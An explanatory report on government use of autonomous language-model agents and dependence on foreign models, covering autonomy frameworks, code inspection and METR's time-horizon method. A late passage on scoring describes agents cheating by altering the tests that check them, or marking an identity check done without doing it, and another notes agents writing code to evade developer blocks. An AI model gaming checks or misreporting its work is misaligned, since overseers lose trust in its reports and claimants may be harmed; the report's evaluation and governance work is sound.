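# Autonomous language models in government and dependence on models built abroad: how to assess both

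## What autonomy and foreign dependence mean when a government uses a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by processing very large quantities of existing writing. Civil servants have used these models for several years to draft letters, summarise documents and translate. In 2026 several governments connected models to official systems, so that one instruction sets off a series of steps, such as fetching records, comparing them and filling in a document. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, written by an international group of officials in September 2026, describes this change as a move from tools that answer questions to systems that act. It also says that the capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

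Most governments get their models from a small number of foreign companies. An official approving a system built on one of these models needs to know how much the system does before a person reviews anything, and how badly the public task would suffer if someone abroad withdrew the model, altered it or read the data passing through it.

### Models, weights and agents

The core of a language model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. The developer starts with random numbers, has computers predict the next fragment of text across an enormous number of examples, and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The developer then trains the model further to give useful answers, and fixes the weights. Running the finished model is called inference. A computer processes the user's text using the weights to produce a likely next fragment, appends it, and repeats until the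 answer is complete. Inference does not change the weights, but the computer's operator can usually read the text and keep a copy.

Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable computers can run it, so it matters a good deal whether the developer releases the weights. Google does not release the weights of its Gemini models, and Anthropic does not release those of Claude. Customers normally use these closed models through hosted access, which means they send text over a network to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and receive an answer. Google also has a separate family of open-weight models, Gemma, whose weights it publishes. An agency can copy an open-weight model onto its own machines, and the developer has no technical means of recalling the copy. However, the agency must then pay for chips and engineers, and it may not have access to the developer's best models. A model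 trained by an organisation under another state's jurisdiction is still foreign-developed when it runs on a ministry's own server, and it keeps any flaws that the training left in it.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as databases or email, that takes a series of steps towards a goal. The model only produces text, but a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands. For example, when the model outputs a request in an agreed format for a claimant's income record, the program fetches the record, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The next output may be another command or a finished letter. This repeats until the task is complete, the process reaches a limit or a person steps in. The surrounding program holds the access rights, so an agency can restrict them there.

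The OECD working group uses "agentic AI" for a larger system of several coordinated agents that break up a complex objective and pursue it over long periods with minimal human supervision. Much of what governments announce under that name is simpler. The program around the model also matters commercially, because it often comes from a different company. Parazzoli and Monge (2026) warn in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* that a government can become locked in to this second supplier as well, since the supplier increasingly holds the context the agents draw on.

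### An invented benefits agency

In an invented example, an agency receives 20,000 benefit claims a month. An agent handles each claim in 10 steps, from reading the form to ordering the payment, for a total of 200,000 steps a month. The agent uses a closed model developed by a foreign company, which the agency reaches through hosted access.

A caseworker takes 30 minutes to process a claim by hand and works 140 hours a month. Processing every claim by hand would take 10,000 hours a month, or 72 caseworkers. The agency has 30 left, and their 4,200 hours a month are enough for 8,400 claims.

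### Operational autonomy and dependence

Operational autonomy is how much a deployed system does, and with what consequences, before a person decides or checks anything. The number of steps is a poor measure of it, because an agent can run a hundred web searches and hand an official a table without deciding anything, while a single step can stop a family's payments. Parazzoli and Monge divide autonomy into initiative (who starts the work) and discretion (how far the agent goes before it checks back with a human), and note that people easily confuse the two. The benefits agent scores high on both, since it starts when a form arrives and continues through to the payment.

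Dependence is the extent to which a public task would stop, worsen or be exposed if an outside party withdrew, changed or inspected the model. A recent example of withdrawal is the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Dependence is measured separately for each task, so the same foreign model can be a convenience in the press office and indispensable in the benefits office.

A system can be low or high on either measure:

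- **Low autonomy, low dependence.** Japan's Digital Agency, in *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"*, announced a translation model for civil servants from Preferred Networks, a Japanese company. An official asks for a translation and reads it. If the model vanished, the office would use another translator, human or otherwise.
- **Low autonomy, high dependence.** Japanese departments take seven hours and 16 minutes on average to draft an answer to a parliamentary question, according to a government survey that The Straits Times cites in *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants*. Suppose a ministry came to rely on one foreign hosted model for these drafts, with an official correcting each one. Nothing would go out unread. But the loss of the model during a parliamentary session would bring the seven hours back at once, and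 the government's unfinished positions would have passed through the supplier's computers.
- **High autonomy, low dependence.** An imaginary town lets an agent renew parking permits without review. The agent runs on an open-weight model on the town's own servers, and a second model stands ready. The agent may make mistakes, but nobody abroad can switch it off.
- **High autonomy, high dependence.** This is the position of the benefits agency.

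In the last case, each measure makes the other worse. The more the agent does unaided, the fewer caseworkers the agency needs day to day, but those caseworkers would also take over if the model became unavailable. The table varies only the number of caseworkers the agency keeps; the supplier, contract and model stay the same.

| Caseworkers kept | Claims they can process by hand in a month | Claims left waiting after a month without the model |
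|---|---|---|
| 72 | 20,160 | 0 |
| 50 | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| 30 | 8,400 | 11,600 |
| 10 | 2,800 | 17,200 |

With 30 caseworkers, 58 per cent of claimants would still be waiting at the end of the first month, and the queue would grow by another 11,600 in the second. Recruitment would come too late for most of these claimants, since new staff need training and the people who could train them would be busy with the queue.

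A change in the model can cause harm that is harder to notice. Suppose the supplier replaces the model with a newer version that wrongly refuses an extra 2 per cent of claims, which is 400 people a month. Caseworkers who handled claims themselves would probably notice unfamiliar refusals within days. If the agent closes claims without a caseworker seeing them, the first sign may be a rise in appeals some months later. The 30 remaining caseworkers could look for the fault by redoing claims by hand, but they could redo only 42 per cent of them even if they did nothing else.

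This argument is weakest where it assumes that staff leave. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the agent programme of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), denies that they need to. In *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*, Zawya reports that he told a workshop that agentic AI "does not replace people, it makes them more capable". Japan's Digital Agency, in *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, gives a severe labour shortage as its reason for adopting AI. A shortage can produce the same result without dismissals, because the office never hires the people who would have known how to do the work. How fast this happens in practice would have to be measured, and so far the case rests on arithmetic like that in the table. The arithmetic does show that an agency can reduce its dependence without changing what the agent does,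 either by keeping more caseworkers than it needs on an ordinary day or by paying for a fallback model.

### Capability, permission and actual use in Japan

Announcements about government agents tend to conflate what a system can do, what its owners allow it to do and what people use it for. "Autonomy level" refers to what the agent is allowed to do, meaning the degree of independence that designers and users grant it. Operational autonomy depends on what people use the agent for.

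Japan's Gennai, a platform that the Digital Agency builds for the whole central government, shows how much autonomy and foreign dependence can differ. About 1,200 of the agency's staff began testing it in May 2025 (福澤, *18万人の政府職員で国産AIを使って・育てる デジ庁の行政AI「源内」は最終実証フェーズへ*, 2026). A pilot across the ministries opened it to about 100,000 people on 29 May 2026 (eWEEK, *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova*, 2026), and the agency expects about 180,000 to have access during the fiscal year (Digital Agency, *Government AI GENAI*). On 20 October 2026 the agency began to introduce Agent Chat, which carries out several tasks from one instruction in ordinary language, such as preparing and translating minutes from a recording of a meeting (Jiji Press, *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform*).

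A second environment, the Workbench, is due around December 2026. Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026) reports that its agents will handle files, execute commands and collect material from websites over tens to hundreds of consecutive steps. That figure is the agency's own description of what its product can do. The agency is more cautious about what it permits. Its standard for Gennai forbids users to trust the output unconditionally and requires a human to check and judge it.

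Use lags behind both. UA.News' *In Japan, AI saved civil servants 110 minutes of work per week* reports, citing The Japan Times, that the agency surveyed ministry staff in August and September and received 6,439 valid replies. Only 10.4 per cent used Gennai almost daily, and 31.2 per cent used it rarely or never. Respondents estimated that they saved an average of 110 minutes a week, though 34.6 per cent had noticed hardly any change. The survey predates Agent Chat, so it covers the older applications for drafting, searching and translating and does not show how much Japanese officials delegate to agents. Mynavi News also notes that although the platform is open to 180,000 people, they are not necessarily all using agents.

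A system can also have more autonomy in practice than its rules suggest. If the benefits agency required a caseworker to approve every claim, the system would have little autonomy on paper. But even if the caseworkers had no other duties, their 4,200 hours would allow only 12.6 minutes for each of the 20,000 claims, compared with the 30 minutes it takes to process one by hand. Under such pressure, people start to approve claims they have not read. An auditor should therefore ask for the approval times, because relying on the rulebook would understate the system's operational autonomy.

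Gennai also lets staff package a procedure as a "skill", a set of instructions for an agent that covers the decision criteria, reference material, checks and exceptions. Other ministries can download and improve it. A skill preserves in writing know-how that would otherwise be lost when an experienced official retires. It could also help a ministry change models, provided the new one follows the same instructions. However, a written skill cannot supply a person with the practice and time to do the work.

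The models in Gennai have been largely foreign. When the Digital Agency announced its cooperation with OpenAI in October 2025, it said that OpenAI's system had performed well on various metrics and that the agency was considering domestic AI for later, according to The Japan News' *Japan's Digital Agency, OpenAI to Collaborate on Development, Use of Gen AI* (2025). By July 2026, the platform included several of Anthropic's Claude models and Amazon's Nova Lite, according to eWEEK. The agency scheduled tests for September to November in which officials choose between answers from foreign and Japanese models without knowing which is which. eWEEK notes that these tests measure which answers people prefer, and those may not be the correct ones.

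### The Emirati target and the Ukrainian assistant

The UAE has set the most ambitious target. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", in the words of the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt it. The announcement does not define when a service counts as having moved. The first four agents, launched on 20 May 2026, were modest tools for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) reports that the customer-service agent gives human staff faster access to information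 and that the tax agent is meant to improve the verification and review of data. If such tools count, the UAE could reach 50 per cent with little operational autonomy, but it has much further to go if only unattended decisions count.

In late November 2026 the cabinet approved a fuller strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, with a first group of 17 national and international partners. They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). One target is to run at least 90 per cent of agent models and systems inside secure government infrastructure (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*). The government also plans a central "control tower" to log what federal agents do (McMullen, *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*). Secure infrastructure at home can limit what outsiders inspect, but it does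 not determine who trained the models or who will supply the next version.

Ukraine offers the public an assistant, Diia.AI, inside Diia, the state's portal and app for official services. Its first service was an income certificate, and on the day of release a quarter of all requests for that certificate came through the chat, according to *A global case study from Google* (2026) by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. In May 2026 the ministry added residency certificates for adults and children, and notices of traffic fines with a payment link. The assistant was still in open beta then, according to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). It has little discretion, because citizens request standard certificates and pay fines themselves. It does take some initiative, since the fine notices arrive without a request.

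Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini, which the ministry uses through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A gateway between the user and the model lets only anonymised information through. This reduces what Google could learn about individuals, but the service would still need another model if Google withdrew this one. However, Danylo Tsvok, the ministry's chief AI officer, told the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал that foreign technology should run on servers under the state's control, and the outlet names the model in Diia.AI as Gemma. Which model it is determines who can turn it off, because the state could keep a copy of Gemma, whereas Google holds the weights of Gemini. The ministry's own pages consistently name Gemini and Vertex AI, so Diia.AI more likely uses a closed model hosted by Google, and Tsvok was probably describing what Ukraine wants to do in the future.

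### Rival meanings of "AI sovereignty"

Governments usually discuss dependence as a matter of AI sovereignty, a term they use in different ways. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026), a survey of products sold under this label, finds that some people use the term to mean self-sufficiency in AI development, while others mean operational control over parts of the supply chain together with continued access to models and infrastructure. Control and access are worth separating because a government can have one without the other. An agency may hold its own encryption keys and logs and still lose access to the model overnight, while another may have a firm guarantee of supply from a company that can read every claim the agency processes.

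Stanford HAI calls self-sufficiency practically impossible and recommends that governments decide how much interdependence to accept, and with whom. Its survey supports part of this. The sovereign products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI give customers more control over infrastructure and data, but customers often still depend on those companies in a different way, and most of the smaller suppliers also build on foreign technology. For example, one of the seven models that 福澤 names in Japan's list of domestic models for trial is Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B, a Japanese adaptation of an open-weight model from Meta, an American company. Japan could keep running it whatever Meta did, but much of what is in the weights comes from Meta's training.

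Calling self-sufficiency in AI "impossible" is more accurate for a country's whole industry than for a single task. A ministry that needs only translation can use a Japanese model today. Japan plans to buy the best of its domestic models from fiscal 2027 and use them alongside foreign ones. That is far from self-sufficiency, but it may be enough for some offices.

For the benefits agency, each meaning leads to a different purchase. Self-sufficiency would require a domestically trained model on domestic computers, however much less accurate that model was. If the agency wanted control over use, it could run a foreign open-weight model on its own servers, where no supplier could read the claims or replace the version. Assured access might require only a firm contract and a second supplier, but the 20,000 claims a month would still pass through a foreign company's computers.

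## Deciding what an agent may do without asking

Whichever of these systems the benefits agency buys, it has to settle which steps the agent may take alone before the first real claim goes through. The model's ability does not answer this, because the program around the model can make it stop for a caseworker before any action. The work has five stages:

1. Split the task into steps, and list the tools and registers that each step uses.
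2. For each step, judge how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the step changes a person's legal position.
3. Give each step an autonomy level no higher than those answers and the law allow, then check that the agency has enough staff to play their part.
4. Build the limits into the program, and have someone who did not write it inspect the code.
5. Record the levels, the reasons and the exact versions of the model and program, with the name of the official who accepts them. Reopen the record when any of this changes.

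### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They grade it in five levels, according to the role left to the user. To separate autonomy from capability, they imagine the same request at each level, with the same model, tools and computer. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

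At level 1 the user is an operator. The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page, but acts only when the user requests or approves it. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and agent plan and divide the work together, and the user can rewrite anything the agent has produced or take over at any point.

The user starts to lose control at level 3, where they act as a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for knowledge and preferences. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to edit the work directly or take it over. At level 4 the user is an approver, and hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can list in advance which actions need approval. The two levels can look alike on a screen because both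 produce questions, but a level 3 agent may ask what a report should look like, while a level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks the user to approve it.

At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and switch the agent off. This is a crude control for a public service, because if the agent mishandles claims from one group of people, the observer can stop it only by switching it off for everyone.

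Engineers have graded automation like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. But the numbering is not standard, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several such schemes. In *Levels of AGI*, an earlier five-level scheme by Morris and colleagues, "consultant" is level 2 and describes the AI, whereas in Feng's scheme it is level 3 and describes the user. A record that gives only "level 3" or "consultant" is therefore ambiguous, so the agency should also write down which scheme it used.

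The schemes also serve different purposes. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, designed theirs to assign liability when an agent causes harm. They start from British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car drives itself. They propose a similar shift towards developers as the user has less control over the agent. They would leave some liability with users, because users who bear none may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. They concede that there is no settled way to measure the levels.

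A supplier's description of its product may not help much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. According to the Index's *Further Details*, business agents operate at autonomy levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. An official may therefore see someone build a workflow by hand at a sales demonstration, but later have one that runs on its own. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour, so the levels they assigned could be wrong for any particular product.

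### Consequence, reversibility and legal effect

These levels describe who is involved but not how much damage the agent could do. Feng and colleagues treat that separately, as "agency". For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day without much risk, while one with many tools may constantly ask for feedback. A government body therefore needs to assess the consequences, reversibility and legal effect of each step.

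The agency should apply the three tests separately, because a step can pass one and fail another. A misread income figure could cause a family to lose its benefit, but anyone can correct it before the decision. Opening a stranger's tax record may cost nobody any money, but the agency cannot take back the disclosure. A routine letter may do no harm in itself but still start the claimant's appeal period.

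Decisions with legal effect are subject to limits that the agency cannot waive. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The wording makes no exception for favourable decisions, but it does allow exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and legislation that authorises the decision and safeguards the person's rights. A benefits agency would normally need such legislation, because people who depend on the money can hardly refuse consent freely.

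An agent's output may still fall under the GDPR's limits on automated decisions (Article 22) even if the agency calls it a recommendation. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to an agent's recommendations if caseworkers nearly always follow them.

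National rules on automated decisions differ. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated decision only where legislation authorises it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. The German Social Code is looser and permits automated decisions on social benefits unless the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the strictest limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, which an agency paying disability benefits would often use. It allows other significant automated decisions with safeguards, including a right to human intervention and to contest the result.

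Administrative law also commonly requires officials to hear people before deciding against them and to give reasons. A language model can write fluent reasons that had nothing to do with the outcome, so the responsible official should be able to trace each reason to a document or a rule.

### The ten steps of a benefits claim

The table applies the tests to the invented agency. Until now its agent has run all ten steps without a pause.

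| Step | A likely serious error | Can anyone undo it? | Legal effect on the claimant? | Caseworker's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the form and documents | Misread income | Yes, before the decision | No | Observer (5) |
| 2. Confirm identity in the population register | Opens a stranger's record | No | No | Approver (4) if several people match |
| 3. Fetch income records | Wrong period | Yes, before the decision | No | Observer (5) |
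| 4. Request any missing papers | Deadline too short | Partly | Yes, if the claim lapses | Approver (4) if the letter sets a deadline |
| 5. Compare the records with the form | Innocent difference taken for a false statement | Yes, before the decision | No | Consultant (3) |
| 6. Calculate the amount | Wrong rate | Yes, before the decision | No | Observer (5) |
| 7. Draft the decision | Wrong reasons | Yes, before the decision | No | Collaborator (2) for refusals and reductions, otherwise observer (5) |
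| 8. Decide the claim | Eligible family gets nothing | On appeal, perhaps months later | Yes | Operator (1) for refusals and reductions; observer (5) for full grants if legislation permits |
| 9. Send the letter | Personal details go to the wrong address | No | Yes, the appeal period starts | Approver (4) if the addresses differ |
| 10. Order the payment or close the claim | Money goes to the wrong account | Seldom | Yes | Approver (4) if the account is new |

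Step 6 can run at level 5 because it needs no language model. Ordinary software can apply the benefit formula to the figures, and the result determines whether steps 7 and 8 go to a caseworker.

The agency then has to check the plan against its 4,200 caseworker hours. Suppose that 15,000 of the month's 20,000 claims end in a full grant and 5,000 in a refusal or reduction. Caseworkers need 2,500 hours to work through those 5,000 from the original documents, at the usual 30 minutes each. Another 3,000 claims need a caseworker's view on a discrepancy at step 5, which takes 500 hours at 10 minutes each. Steps 2, 4, 9 and 10 produce 6,000 approvals, which take 300 hours at three minutes each. The total is 3,300 hours. The remaining 900 hours are enough to redo 1,800 of the full grants, or 12 per cent, by hand as a check.

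So the plan fits only if legislation permits automated grants. Otherwise, a caseworker would also have to decide the 15,000 grants, and the 900 hours would allow 3.6 minutes for each. The agency would then have to hire people or accept a queue.

No single level describes this system. A person takes part in 19,000 of the month's 200,000 steps, so more than 90 per cent run unattended. That suggests level 5, but this label would leave out the fact that caseworkers decide every refusal. Level 1 would be accurate for the refusals but would leave out 13,200 full grants that nobody reads. Level 3, as a compromise, would describe one step in ten. The Emirati target has the same difficulty, because a single service can mix levels.

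The agency may also choose a lower level than the tests require. Feng and colleagues point out that people develop skill in a task by doing part of it themselves, and recommend level 2 where that skill matters. These caseworkers need it because they would have to take over if the foreign model became unavailable. Redoing 1,800 claims a month keeps them in practice and catches errors.

### Inspecting the program

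A table of levels has no effect until the software around the model enforces it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking this by reading that software, called the orchestration code. The inspector doesn't have to run the agent, so the check costs less than a live test and cannot set off a real payment.

They score five attributes, each as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two of these, actions and environment, concern the agent's potential impact, and the other three concern oversight. To try the method, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for assembling agents. For each attribute, they looked for certain settings in the code. For instance, one AutoGen setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Another determines whether code the agent writes runs inside a container, a closed-off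 part of the computer, or directly on the machine.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications scored "higher", out of ten | Agreement between the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run arbitrary code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Reaches both the internet and the host machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
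| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The last column is Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Across all attributes it was 0.64, which the researchers call substantial. The raters agreed least about actions, because developers add their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so the relevant code is not all in one place. A benefits agency most needs to know what an agent can do to people's records and money, and it can make inspection easier by requiring a complete list of tools.

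The pilot's ten applications are too few to show how developers build agents in general, and agent software has changed since. But most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, which suggests that defaults matter. One project, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the container. A buyer should therefore ask for cautious default settings and a written explanation of every departure from them.

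For the benefits agent, the inspector would trace the commands that matter most. The function that records a refusal of benefits should fail unless it receives a caseworker's decision. A prompt telling the model to ask first is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may produce the command anyway. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential, which is a good reason to list those actions in the program.

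Inspecting an agent's code cannot reveal behaviour that appears only when the agent handles real cases, or what happens when an outside register is down. A program may include a human in the loop who talks to one agent while several others work out of sight. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several searches is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on which kinds of action need approval. Code also cannot show whether a caseworker reads what is on the screen. Inspection requires access to the code, which a foreign supplier may refuse unless the contract provides for it.

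### Certificates and the agency's own record

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's level of autonomy. The "autonomy certificate" would be a digital document stating the highest level at which the agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which gives arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The certifying body could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or send the agent back to the developer. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

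The tests would start with no human help and add more in each round, from simple approvals to closer involvement, until the agent reached a set success rate. The agent's autonomy level would depend on how much help it had needed. This level would not show whether the agent must get permission before acting. An agent might fail the unaided round because it could not do the task, or because its program was waiting for an approval that never came. Both agents would receive a lower level, but only the second has a control that would stop it from acting alone, so a certifier would need to examine the code as well as the score.

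Certificates are a proposal, but an agency can already keep a record with the same contents, plus the results of the three tests, the legislation behind any automated decision and the conditions for each approval. The renewal rule is hardest to follow for an agent that depends on a foreign hosted model, because the supplier may change the model and make the record out of date, possibly without anyone at the agency knowing.

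### Whether any agent should be fully autonomous

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that no one should build agents at the top of the autonomy scale. They considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks increase as people hand over more control. An error in an early step carries into later ones, and an agent with access to several systems can combine harmless actions into a harmful result. They accept that autonomy can bring benefits, such as efficiency, but found no clear benefit in full autonomy. They based their assessment on earlier research and product descriptions, and did not measure how often agents at different levels of autonomy cause harm.

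They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and people discovered the mistake by checking one warning system against another. This is a good argument for human control, but only when people have a second source of information, as they did then. A caseworker who sees only the agent's summary of a claim has nothing to check it against, so under the plan above, caseworkers go back to the original documents.

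One counterargument is that autonomy can be safe enough for narrow tasks. Feng and colleagues say that even a fairly weak agent can act alone on simple, well-defined work, and that level 5 autonomy may be justified in a closed environment where the agent cannot affect the outside world. They add that human intervention can make the result worse, for example when the information is too complex for the user to follow.

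Much of this disagreement comes from how "fully autonomous" is defined. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. Below that point, developers still decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that can write new functions can get around such a block in ways nobody foresaw. Feng's level 5 means only that no user takes part. The imaginary town's parking-permit agent would be at level 5 even with fixed tools, but Mitchell's objection would not apply to it. The same ambiguity may explain why *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while the AI Agent Index puts browser agents at levels 4 to 5.

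An agency can therefore accept Mitchell's ban and still automate some steps completely. The benefits agent does not need to write code, so the agency should not give it the tools to do so. Part of the objection still stands, because a narrow task can go wrong on a large scale. If a revised form led the agent to misread one box, it could make the same mistake in thousands of full grants before the month's checks were finished, and the agency would have to ask families for the money back. Limiting the kind of action does not prevent this, so the program also needs to limit the number of grants, for example by having the agent pause for a caseworker's review when a day's grants are well above the usual number.

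## Measuring how far an agent can work unaided

A cap on the number of grants limits the damage from a repeated mistake, but the agency still needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes. It can consult published tests of what models can do and records of how people use agents elsewhere, and it can run its own trial on past claims. Only the trial gives an error rate for benefit claims. The published figures help the agency choose which models to try, and suppliers quote them, so officials should know how researchers produce them.

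### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. METR then connects the model to tools, adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks, runs the agent six times on each task in the main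 set, and scores the runs with software.

The last stage is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.5 or 0.8 and solving for t gives the 50 or 80 per cent time horizon.

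Suppose an invented agent has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length (β = 0.69). The curve then gives these values:

| Success rate | Odds of success | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 73 seconds |

A benefits agency cares most about the 99 per cent horizon in the bottom row, which METR does not publish. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

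The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often take it for the length of time the agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their reliability also varies among tasks of the same length, so an agent does not have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the benefits agent behaved in the same way, its failures would repeatedly affect the same kinds of claimant.

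Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Likewise, the agency's 20,000 claims would take people 10,000 hours in total, but they count as a 30-minute task because each claim takes 30 minutes.

### Recent values and the shortage of long tasks

Horizons have grown very quickly. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes, and METR estimated nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

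The warning is needed because estimating a 50 per cent point requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Once a model passes almost everything, the researchers have to extend the curve beyond their longest tasks, where they have no data. Long tasks are also expensive to time, because it means paying several professionals for days of work that they may not complete. Even among the 228 tasks that METR was using, 29 per cent had no valid human measurement, so METR used an expert's value instead.

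On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. He takes these figures from The Information and does not give the success rate. He adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the working week is a rough figure.

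The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference in speed between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

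There is little reason to trust a success rate for benefit claims read off the curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for models. A claim takes 30 minutes and its ten steps average three minutes each, so the length of the work is a poor guide to whether the agent will get it right. Even if the curve did hold for claims, with a 40-hour horizon and the slope from the invented example, the odds of completing a 30-minute task would be 80 to 1, which would leave about 250 failed claims a month.

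### Scoring runs that cheat

An agent scored by software can sometimes pass without doing the work, for instance by altering the test that checks its answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

Researchers could justify more than one way of scoring runs in which the agent cheats. They could count such a run as a failure because the agent did not do the task, but this could understate what the model is capable of, since the agent might have managed the task honestly if the loophole had been closed. Leaving the run out avoids that problem, but assumes that the agent would have done as well on it as on the others. Suppose that six runs of one task include two honest passes, two cheats and two failures. The success rate is 33 per cent if the cheats count as failures, 50 per cent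 if the researchers leave them out and 67 per cent if they count as passes. If this happened on many of the longest tasks, the choice could move the horizon considerably, because there are few other tasks of that length to balance them.

The choice is easier for a benefits agency. An agent that marks an identity check as complete without opening the population register has failed, even if it could have done the check properly. The agency should count this as an error and also record it separately, because the remedy is to close the loophole in the program.

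### Test tasks and real assignments

Unlike most office work, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The November update therefore included work that needs judgement. In one task, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful. The best result, from Claude Opus 5.5, received a grade that Faisal quotes as "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

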